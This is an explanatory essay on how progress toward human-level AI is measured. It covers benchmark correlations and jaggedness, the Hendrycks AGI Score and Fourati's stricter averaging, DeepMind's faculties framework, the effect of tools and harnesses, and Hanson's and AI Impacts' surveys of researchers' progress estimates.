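The explanation needs a proper test, because it can't be proved wrong if we call the data for a skill thin only after machines turn out to lack that skill. *Cognitive Dark Matter* does predict that training on data about how people think, and not only on what they produce, should yield more general models with fewer gaps.

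Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system beats most people at some tasks and fails at others that look easy. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) therefore describes AI progress as an uneven frontier, and finds that researchers have only begun to study the unevenness systematically.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then get a similar-looking one wrong with complete confidence. A change in phrasing or formatting can be enough to cause the error. The paper also cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

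This makes it hard to say when an ability has arrived. If a model can solve a kind of problem when it is worded one way but not another, the arrival date depends on how reliable we require the model to be.

### The high jump

If AI abilities arrived in a fixed order, every model would pass the tests that weaker models pass and then some more, always in the same order. The high jump works this way. Anyone who can clear 1.80 metres can normally clear 1.70, so we can predict from a single number which heights a jumper will clear. We can therefore look for a fixed order in AI by asking how much of a model's results a single number can predict.

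Psychologists have asked the same question about people for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and proposed that a general factor, *g*, influenced all their marks. To look for such a factor, researchers measure the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers then use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities that would produce these correlations.

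A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between test takers. The share it captures is called the "variance explained". If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, this share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. With ten tests, it is 73% if the correlations are 0.7, and 10% if the tests are unrelated, which is no more than a single test would capture.

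LLMs' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the results of 591 LLMs on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. In an earlier study, Ilić found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in scores. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), and found that the first principal component explained about 80% of the variance and the first three together about 97%.

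Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found something similar in 2025. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second that barely stands out from noise. Models that score high on the second, which is named after Anthropic's Claude, are good at agentic tasks, in which they act on their own with tools, but bad at vision and apparently at mathematics. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model's rank in coding is a decent guide to its rank in mathematics.

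An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* uses this conflict to argue that the tests must cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence before an analysis can reveal how those aspects are related. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people, and AI may need different ones.

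Still, a large shared component is good evidence that LLMs improve broadly and that better models mostly keep the abilities of weaker ones. It is much weaker evidence that LLMs are on a path to human-level AI.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations come out higher for benchmarks that span many years with few results, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. An analysis of cars across the decades would also find a strong general factor, since a car from 2020 is faster, safer and more economical than one from 1950, but this wouldn't mean that cars were turning into a different kind of vehicle.

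The analysis also can't show that every model lacks some ability, because factor analysis works on differences between test takers. If all the models scored zero on a test, as GPT-5 did on storing long-term memories, the test would drop out of the analysis and the general factor would look just as strong.

Krakauer (2026) also notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general" intelligence in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. If some pocket calculators worked well and others had dying batteries, the good ones would beat the bad ones at addition, subtraction and division. The calculators would therefore show a strong general factor, even though they can only do arithmetic.

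These samples also don't usually include people. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for LLMs, and others are the reverse, so a scale that orders tests by difficulty for LLMs won't order them correctly for people. We therefore can't locate human-level ability just by extending the scale upwards.

Even a perfect single measure of overall capability wouldn't settle the order in which abilities arrive, because that order can depend on the score that counts as a pass. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, with a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score of a model at each point on the scale. Epoch AI notes that some of these curves are steeper than others, and such curves can cross. Suppose that models at three successive points on the scale score 40%, 60% and 80% on a translation test, and 10%, 50% and 95% on a coding test. Models pass the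 translation test first if the pass mark is 60%, but the coding test first if it is 90%.

### What a network learns first

Researchers can also see when each skill appears in a single model by testing its checkpoints, which are copies that developers often save at many points during training.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), used three network designs (the transformer, Mamba and RWKV), and learned from two collections of text. All of them went through the same phases during training.

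A language model first learns which words are common, so it would continue almost any sentence, such as "She put the kettle on the", with a word like "the" or "of". It then learns which words tend to follow the previous word, then the previous two words, and so on. "Table" becomes a likely guess after "on the", and "stove" becomes likely once the model also uses the word "kettle". Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the surrounding text.

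That sequence is very regular, but learning to guess the next word from the last three is much simpler than learning to plan or prove theorems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks skills more directly in nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It finds that the skills emerge in a consistent order, though their timing varies much more between models.

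The paper calls this the implicit curriculum hypothesis, part of which is that the order reflects how skills are built from other skills. For example, producing a French plural combines forming plurals with translating into French. The researchers predicted how a model's score on a combined task would develop during training without testing the model on that task. They used only how close such tasks lay to one another in the model's internal representations. The predictions scored between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

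Jikai Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for dependencies in finished models instead, in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They used the results of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. Many of these models were adapted from the same few base models, and they adjusted for the base model because a good one tends to improve all of its adapted versions at everything. They inferred a chain in which general problem-solving improves the ability to follow instructions, which improves mathematical reasoning.

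This result is interesting, but I wouldn't conclude from it that AI abilities arrive in a fixed order. It depends on assumptions about how hidden abilities produce scores, including that the relations are linear.

Part of the chain may come from how the tests are scored, because a model that ignores the instructions for formatting its answer can lose marks for mathematics it got right. The chain also doesn't establish the order in which abilities arrive, since better instruction-following may help with mathematics without having to come first.

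An October 2026 experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* shows how loosely a skill can depend on its prerequisite. The experiment uses an artificial task with two layers. In the lower layer, a network has to work out five sums from a board of records. The upper layer sets the odds for the next board by combining the category of the first sum with a mode carried over from earlier boards, so it logically depends on the lower layer.

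The researchers trained networks on the upper layer and found that the networks had learned the lower layer only unevenly. The gaps in what they learned accounted for some, but not all, of their mistakes on the upper layer. The upper layer uses only the first of the five sums, so training on it does little to teach a network the other four. The networks therefore learned the upper layer with only part of the lower one in place. The task is tiny compared with anything an LLM does, but it is one of the few cases in which we know exactly what depends on what.

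### Children and language models

The studies of training largely agree. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites further work that finds broadly consistent learning sequences across model families, mixtures of training text and random starting points. But all these systems learn by predicting human text, most of it from similar sources, so the agreement shows only that similar systems learn in a similar order.

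Developers can also train models in a different order from the one children follow, with formal logic before language. *Logic Before Language* trains models on formal derivations, the step-by-step proofs of symbolic logic, before they see any ordinary language, and reports that this helps them acquire skills later.

In 2023, Linnea Evanson and colleagues trained 48 small language models and compared their progress with the speech of 54 children. Like the children, the models learned language skills in a systematic order, but only some of the stages were the same for both. The models didn't finish one skill before starting the next. Even the skills they mastered last improved from the beginning of training.

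Outside language, the order in which LLMs gain abilities differs much more from the order in which children do. Children walk, recognise their parents and remember where things are kept years before they do algebra, but LLMs learned algebra without being able to walk. Narrow programs depart even further from the human order, since AlphaGo beat the best Go players but could not use language.

AlphaGo was arguably never going to become a general intelligence, and a system that does become one might still have to acquire its abilities in a certain order. Some skills consist of other skills, and a system can't combine skills it doesn't have in any form. But this establishes only a few prerequisites and leaves most of the order open. The known sequences cover only what LLMs have already learned, so they don't show whether lasting memory has to come before the other missing abilities, after them,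 or at all.

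## How is a percentage calculated from a list of human abilities?

We can put a percentage on AI progress without knowing what order abilities arrive in, but the result depends on which abilities are listed and how their scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from research on human intelligence and added up the scores, which gave GPT-5 57%. Fourati used a stricter rule and got 24%. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework doesn't combine the scores.

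### From IQ tests to ten abilities

The list behind the 57% comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which describes human intelligence in three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a short string of digits. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as short-term memory, each covering several narrow ones. The top layer is Spearman's general factor, *g*. Psychologists derived these layers by factor analysis of people's scores on many kinds of tests. Almost all major IQ tests now draw on the theory.

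Krakauer remarks that people had mostly debated whether AI was generally intelligent without consulting this research. An advantage of using it is that a developer can't pass by picking only the abilities its system happens to have, because psychologists settled the structure of human abilities before anyone was arguing about LLMs. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with this advantage, but distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight the results.

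The first decision is which abilities to list. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical and sensory abilities such as smell and touch, and combined general and specialist knowledge into one ability. They also split the storage and retrieval of long-term memories into two abilities, as a newer version of the theory does. The resulting list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the AGI Score.

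### Grading by hand

The table shows the points that each model earned, out of ten per ability. One point is 1% of the AGI Score.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
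| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remember a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech with noise in the background | 0 | 6 |
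| Speed | Say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The ten points for each ability are divided among narrower ones, and most of these have a pass mark. For example, a model gets two points for transcribing clear recordings with fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong, which is the human error rate, and two more for matching people on harder recordings. It gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. In the pattern puzzles, it gets one point for beating half of all people and two for beating 90%. It takes these puzzles twice, once described in words and once with pictures.

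The tests of memory storage take longer. A tester might give the system a 3,000-word story, teach it a cipher, or show it several faces with names. The system then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences before the tester asks about the material. The tester must start a new session and switch off tools such as internet search. Otherwise the system could look back at the story, which would test its working memory instead. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of these tests.

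GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for seeing or hearing. Reasoning contributed seven and mathematics six. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

Much of the grading relies on human judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks with examples and expect a tester to check by hand whether a system can really do each one. Passing an existing benchmark is often only part of the evidence. They hope this approach will keep the definition useful for longer than a fixed set of questions, which developers can train on and which may cover only part of a skill. They accept that different people may give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

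We don't know how precise GPT-5's score of 57% is. It was published without a margin of error, and the first version of the paper put it at 58%. A one-point change is harmless in itself, but it would help to know whether a second team of graders would get 56% or 45%.

Anyone could grade a newer model, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also uses the published scores. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from August 2025, not of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

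### What a point is worth

Pass marks can make progress look sudden or hide it. A model gets four points for retrieving facts accurately if it makes up fewer than 5% of its answers to a set of short factual questions, with search switched off. Cutting that rate from 50% to 6% adds no points, although users would probably notice it much more than a further cut to 4%. The further cut adds four points, as many as GPT-4 got for all of mathematics.

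The ten abilities have equal weights, but the narrower abilities within them don't. Transcribing speech is worth four points and having a natural voice is worth three. Planning is worth only one, as is adapting when the rules of a task change without warning, which GPT-5 couldn't do.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally because they didn't know which matter most in AI. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving it extra weight. The team thinks this relationship may not hold in machines. That is a fair reason not to copy human weights, but it doesn't show that equal weights are correct.

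The percentages depend on how much weight each ability gets. If each weight can be anything from 5% to 15%, as long as the weights add up to 100%, GPT-5's score ranges from 43.5% to 70.5% and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. Each model scores highest when the weights favour the abilities it is best at, and lowest when they favour the ones it is worst at. The ranking of the two models is much more reliable than either percentage, because GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

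Changing the list can matter as much as changing the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC theory to score how general a system is, but leaves memory and speed off its list because it measures them in a separate performance test. If we drop working memory, both kinds of long-term memory, and speed from the Hendrycks list, GPT-5 gets 46 points out of 60, or 77%. The paper has good reasons for measuring these abilities separately, but someone who reads only its generality score could easily miss a model's severe memory problems.

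The meaning of 100% is also unclear, because Hendrycks and colleagues give no AGI Score for an actual well-educated adult. Full marks on the pattern puzzles require scoring higher than 90% of the population. Another point is for making short, realistic videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which people can't do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues know this and include image and video generation as a stand-in for imagination, but even a brilliant, well-educated adult would score below 100% if tested without tools.

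The table is still useful. It shows that GPT-5 could do calculus but couldn't remember a story in a new session, which is much more informative than calling it a level-two AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing this cognitive profile, the separate result for each ability, alongside the total AGI Score. They warn that the total "could be misleading" because it can hide a serious failure. Even so, Adam Khoja, a co-author, has used the AGI Score to forecast when AGI will arrive.

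### Averages that punish weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. But under their AGI Score, a model with no lasting memory can make up the lost points in other abilities.

Fourati's objection is about this compensability. He uses the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable number, *p*, that sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. To calculate it, write each score as a number between 0 and 1, raise it to the power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and raise that to the power 1/*p*. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the formula is:

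((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *sₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weak scores. The formula doesn't work when *p* is 0, but as *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, so in the limit, high scores on other abilities can't make up for the weakest one.

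If a system has only two abilities and scores 50% on both, all of these averages are 50%. If it scores 90% on one and 10% on the other, the average depends on *p*, as the middle column of the table shows. The other columns give Fourati's results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| *p* | Scores of 90% and 10% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 50% | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 16% | 50% |
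| 0 (geometric mean) | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 31.5% | 7% | 24% |

Fourati thinks the ordinary average is too generous and the harmonic mean too harsh, since the harmonic mean stays near zero while a system is making real progress. So he calculates the result for many values of *p* between −1 and 1 and averages them, which gives the last row of the table. He calls this the area under the curve and treats it as a measure of how coherent a system's abilities are.

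Averaging over a range of *p* is a reasonable way to avoid relying on one arbitrary value, but the range is arbitrary too. Almost all of GPT-5's 24% comes from values of *p* above zero. When *p* is below zero, the result is close to zero because GPT-5 can't store memories. If Fourati had averaged only from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 45%.

He argues for a stricter rule partly because human abilities depend on one another, but GPT-5 breaks that pattern by doing mathematics without lasting memory. He also takes correlations between people's test scores as a sign that abilities reinforce each other. But correlated scores don't show that one ability needs another, since a good education or good health could improve both.

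IQ tests also add up points from different parts, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. This does little harm for people, because their abilities are correlated and hardly anyone combines perfect mathematics with no memory. LLMs do have such profiles, so the rule for combining scores matters much more for them.

A few people have had a similar profile. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ stayed above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. As Fourati says, an average would hide what was wrong with him. But Fourati's measure gives about 38% to a system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. That seems far too low for a mind like Molaison's, since he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords.

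### How small is zero?

A single zero causes a problem for the stricter averages. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so one zero makes it zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with 0.000001, which he calls a floor. The floor has a large effect on the total, although he considers it small enough not to affect the scores, and it does leave the other nine unchanged.

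Using the later table, in which GPT-5 has 57%, we can recalculate the results with different floors:

| Floor | GPT-5's geometric mean | GPT-5's average over *p* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (Fourati's choice) | 15% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |

To calculate the geometric mean, we multiply GPT-5's nine other scores together, which gives about 0.00726, then multiply by the floor of 0.000001 and take the tenth root. The result is 0.15, or 15%. Making the floor ten times higher multiplies the result by 1.26, the tenth root of ten, so the choice of floor matters however small the floor is. With a floor of one trillionth, the geometric mean would be 4%.

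Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest ability that the tests can detect. In that case, 0.000001 is much too small. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so a zero only means that the model didn't earn one point out of ten. They describe the models' memory storage as "near 0%", and their tests can't show whether GPT-5 has a millionth of a human's ability or a twentieth. If it has a twentieth, the geometric mean would be 45%.

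The size of the floor also determines how much a small improvement raises Fourati's measure. Suppose GPT-5's ability to store memories improved from zero to 1% of human level and nothing else changed. Its AGI Score would rise by a tenth of a point, while Fourati's measure would rise from 23% to 36%. Users would probably not notice such a small improvement in memory.

Fourati also imagines a future model that scores 30% for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Based on the later table, it would get 60% on the AGI Score and 54% on his measure. He sees the large increase in his measure as a strength, because fixing the worst weakness ought to help the most.

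We can also reach 54% without improving the model. The older version of CHC theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If we combine them, GPT-5 scores four points out of 20 for long-term memory, or 20%, and none of the nine abilities has a score of zero. Its ordinary average is then 61%, and Fourati's measure gives 54% instead of 23%. Psychologists split long-term memory in two for reasons unrelated to AI, but that split accounts for more than half of the apparent gap between Fourati's result and the ordinary average.

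Splitting the abilities further has the opposite effect. Fourati applies the geometric mean within each of the ten abilities and finds that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, because it scored zero on adapting to new rules. Its hearing score falls from 60% to almost zero, although it transcribes speech as well as people do, because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic. But the same method would give a hearing score of almost zero to a person who understands every word and can't keep a beat. Any ability, if divided finely enough, will include some part that a system lacks.

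### Agreement with puzzles

Fourati compares his measure with other tests to check that it tracks something real. One is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The Pro version of GPT-5 scored about 18% and another version scored about 10%. Both are closer to his 24% than to 58%. On a collection of hard reasoning problems, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to Fourati's 7%.

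This is weak support, and we wouldn't expect the numbers to match even if the measure were correct. GPT-5 solved 18% of the puzzles. It would have scored higher if the designers had included more easy ones, but its abilities would have been no more coherent. There are also hundreds of AI benchmarks, so anyone defending a number can find a test with a roughly matching score. GPT-5 did very well on many mathematics tests, but nobody concludes from this that it is 90% of the way to AGI.

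The comparison has also become less convincing. In February 2026, half a year after GPT-5's release, Google reported that its Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2. Fourati's measure would have had to rise about as quickly to keep matching the ARC-AGI-2 scores. But if Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored zero for storing memories, it couldn't score more than 38% on his measure, however good it was at everything else. ARC-AGI-2 mostly tests reasoning, which developers can improve without giving a model a lasting memory.

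A better test would be whether the measure predicts something the ordinary average doesn't. If unbalanced abilities limit what systems can do, then of two models with the same AGI Score, the one with fewer weaknesses should do better at long and varied jobs. Comparing two models can't show this if one scores at least as high as the other on every ability.

### Ten faculties and no total

DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, gives no total score, so it needs no rule for calculating one. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and doesn't know) and executive functions such as planning. It also includes problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

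They draw on brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models as well as test scores. This matters for abilities that ordinary intelligence tests barely measure, such as metacognition. An AI doctor, like a human one, would need it to know when to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A model loses points on the Hendrycks list for making up facts, but the list does not score knowing the limits of one's own knowledge separately.

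The evaluation has three stages. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty and be held out, meaning that developers have never seen them and can't have trained their models on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. Third, the evaluators calculate the share of these adults that the system beats on each faculty.

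This would fix several problems with the AGI Score. Real people would take the tests, so we would know what human level means on every task. Nobody would have to decide how many points planning should count for compared with a natural voice. The evaluators would also report how uncertain each result is, since generative AI can answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

However, most adults would fail this test of human-level intelligence, because passing requires beating the median adult on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that does this as one that matches at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, one in eleven would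 be.

If a system must pass on all ten faculties, no strength can make up for a weakness. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty would fail at some real tasks that most people can do. That is plausible, but ordinary people have weaknesses too, and they work around them by asking friends for help, writing shopping lists, and choosing jobs that suit them.

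The framework also has much less data behind it than the AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two real models and published the points for each task, which is why we can criticise the 57%. The framework's published profiles are of three imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for many of the faculties. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

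### Can a machine take a human test?

Both lists depend on the assumption that a test designed for people measures the same thing in an AI. A short test can be used to measure a much broader ability in people because researchers have checked that the two are correlated. For example, people who can repeat a long string of digits backwards usually also do well on other tasks that demand a lot of working memory. An LLM might repeat the digits easily and still lose track of a complicated argument. Before using the digit test for LLMs, we would have to check that the correlation holds for them too.

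The same question can also be difficult for people and LLMs for different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues ask models how many times "r" appears in "raspberry". A child who can read sees the letters and counts them. An LLM usually receives text in chunks that can be as long as a word, so it may have to recall how a chunk is spelled. Burnell and colleagues point out that people have no equivalent of this direct perception of text. A wrong answer is still informative about the model, but it isn't evidence that the model would struggle to understand a novel, as it might be for a child.

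An LLM's training data may also include the test. Developers sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in a benchmark, and famous psychological tests are widely available online. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions and using similar ones that aren't in the training data, and they keep two sets of pattern puzzles private. DeepMind's held-out tasks would also protect against this, as long as they stay private.

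Holding out the questions wouldn't show whether they measure the right thing. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real jobs. If models with better attention scores are no better at any real task, the attention test measures something that matters only in people, or not much at all. Neither list has yet passed this kind of check for AI.

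Human tests are still useful here because the goal is to compare AI with humans. If a system can't recall yesterday's conversation, it can't do something that nearly every adult can, and we can establish that without a theory of how memory works. We need such a theory only when we use a few test results to draw conclusions about thousands of untested tasks.

### Calculators and notebooks

The most practical disagreement is over which tools a system may use. People normally take intelligence tests without a phone or a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise don't let LLMs use tools in many of their tests, including the memory tests, though they allow search for questions about current affairs. They use the term "capability contortion" for when a model uses tools or other strengths to get around a missing ability. For instance, searching the internet can stop a model from inventing a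 fact, but the model still can't reliably recall the fact from memory.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't reveal how their products work, and it may be impossible to separate the model from the other parts. People will use the complete product, so they may not learn what they want to know from a test of the model alone. The human brain also has specialised parts, such as the visual cortex, and we test people's intelligence with all of them working.

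They admit that this creates problems of its own. If a system can search for the date of a battle, a history question no longer tests its memory. A better harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, could also make the same model look more intelligent, much as a calculator can raise a person's score on a math test without making them smarter.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with one harness and 99.9% with another. According to AGI Society, the second harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Without it, the model has less of its earlier thinking to work with. It is debatable whether that is an unfair handicap or whether the second harness does part of the remembering for the model.

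Whether an AI should be tested with tools depends on what we want to know. If a company wants to know whether an AI can handle its customer complaints, it should test the AI with every tool it will have at work. If we want to know whether LLMs have acquired a particular human ability, we have to take away the tools that could replace that ability. Both results are useful, but it makes no sense to average them.

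The two methods could score the same memory system differently. Suppose a product saves notes about each conversation and reads them at the start of the next one. If the tester removes the notes, the product gets zero for memory storage on the Hendrycks test. DeepMind's method would count the notes as part of the system, provided that the people in the sample could also keep notes, and might rank the product above most of them. The notes might let the product remember a customer's address but not learn a trade, which takes practice as well as facts. We couldn't tell from either result alone which of these it could do.

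## What do researchers say when asked how far their field has come?

Asking researchers how far their field has come is simpler than scoring a system against a list of abilities, which takes tests, weights and a rule for combining the results. The economist Robin Hanson started asking in 2012, after a conference on the use of probability in AI. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and the talks made him think about how much had changed. The demonstration that most impressed him was of a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 27% of its sentences true, and only 8% described an important event in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" for such a hard problem.

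Robin Hanson asked people with 20 years in a field how far it had come in that time, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. He guessed 5–10% for work on probability, and a few veterans at a conference roughly agreed. He kept asking at workshops and private events until 2017, and collected answers from about 15 experts. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists them by field, and the table shows a selection.

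| Expert | Field | Year | Progress in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 2013 | 20% |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Less than 1% |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Less than 1% |
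| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Less than 0.5% |

Two experts also said that constraint satisfaction, which covers problems like fitting classes into a timetable, had passed human level before the 20 years began.

The experts were measuring from where their field stood 20 years earlier, so none of these answers means that AI was 10% of the way to human level. A field that was halfway to human level in 1992 and then covered 10% of the remaining distance would have been 55% of the way there in 2012.

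Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it 20 years earlier, which keeps the field's failures in the assessment. In hindsight, it is easy to define a field by whatever worked. For example, someone who had spent the 1990s trying to make computers understand stories could later call the field "text search" and report success.

Hanson chose his sample much less carefully. He asked people he happened to meet, at least one of whom had just attended one of his talks, and he had published his own guess before most of them answered.

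### Dividing by a small number

To turn such an answer into a date, Hanson assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. If a field covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, its pace was *f*/*t* per year. The remaining distance is 1 − *f*, so the time left is:

*t*(1 − *f*) / *f*

A field that had come 10% of the way in 20 years would need another 180 years (20 × 0.9 / 0.1) at the same rate. Since most of the answers were 10% or less, Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe "a great many centuries".

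The formula magnifies small differences between the answers. Hanson could only narrow his own guess to 5–10%, but 10% leaves 180 years and 5% leaves 380. Cardie and Kautz were both judging language, yet her answer implies 2093 and his implies 2196.

Combining the fields into one forecast requires another assumption. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. For Hanson's survey, this gives the year 2392, the same year that a 5% answer from 2012 gives. If human-level AI instead requires every field to reach human level, it arrives only when the slowest field does, which is no earlier than about the year 6000 based on Husfeldt's answer.

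### 24 years or 142

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, which included the questions about laundry and theorems, also included a version of Hanson's question. Each researcher named the area of AI they had worked in longest. They then considered three points: where the area was when they started, where it was at the time of the survey, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at its tasks. They estimated what fraction of the distance from the first point to the third the area had covered so far.

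AI Impacts received 111 answers and excluded the four that put progress at 100% or more. It applied the constant-pace formula to each of the remaining 107 and took the median.

| Respondents | Number | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Less than 10 years in their area | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Named machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
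| Named a narrower area | 70 | 44 |

The last two counts add up to 139, so at least one of them must be wrong unless AI Impacts counted some people twice.

Experience makes the largest difference, possibly because people with short careers are too easily impressed. Another possibility is that most of the progress is recent, in which case newcomers and veterans can agree about everything that happened and still get different results from the formula.

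Suppose an area had 100 problems to solve in 1996, and researchers solved 10 of them by 2011 and another 20 by 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen the field cover 30% of the distance in 20 years. At that pace, the rest would take about 47 more years. A colleague who started in 2011, when 90 problems remained, has seen 20 of them solved in five years, or 22% of the distance. At that pace, the rest would take only 17.5 more years. Both are right about the progress they saw, but their estimates differ because the formula assumes that the average pace each of them saw will last.

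Answers to another question suggest that this explains at least part of the gap. Two thirds of the respondents (67%) said progress in their area was accelerating. But whether to use the newcomers' estimate or the veterans' depends on whether the recent pace continues or was a temporary boom. Also, only eight respondents had 20 years' experience, so a few more answers could have changed the 142 considerably.

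The choice of fields may also account for some of the gap between Hanson's 372 years and AI Impacts' 36. The 2016 survey went only to machine learning researchers, and some of them named as their area "deep learning" or "deep neural networks", methods that had recently started to work very well. Hanson, whose rule was not to draw boundaries around the successes, included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in 2016.

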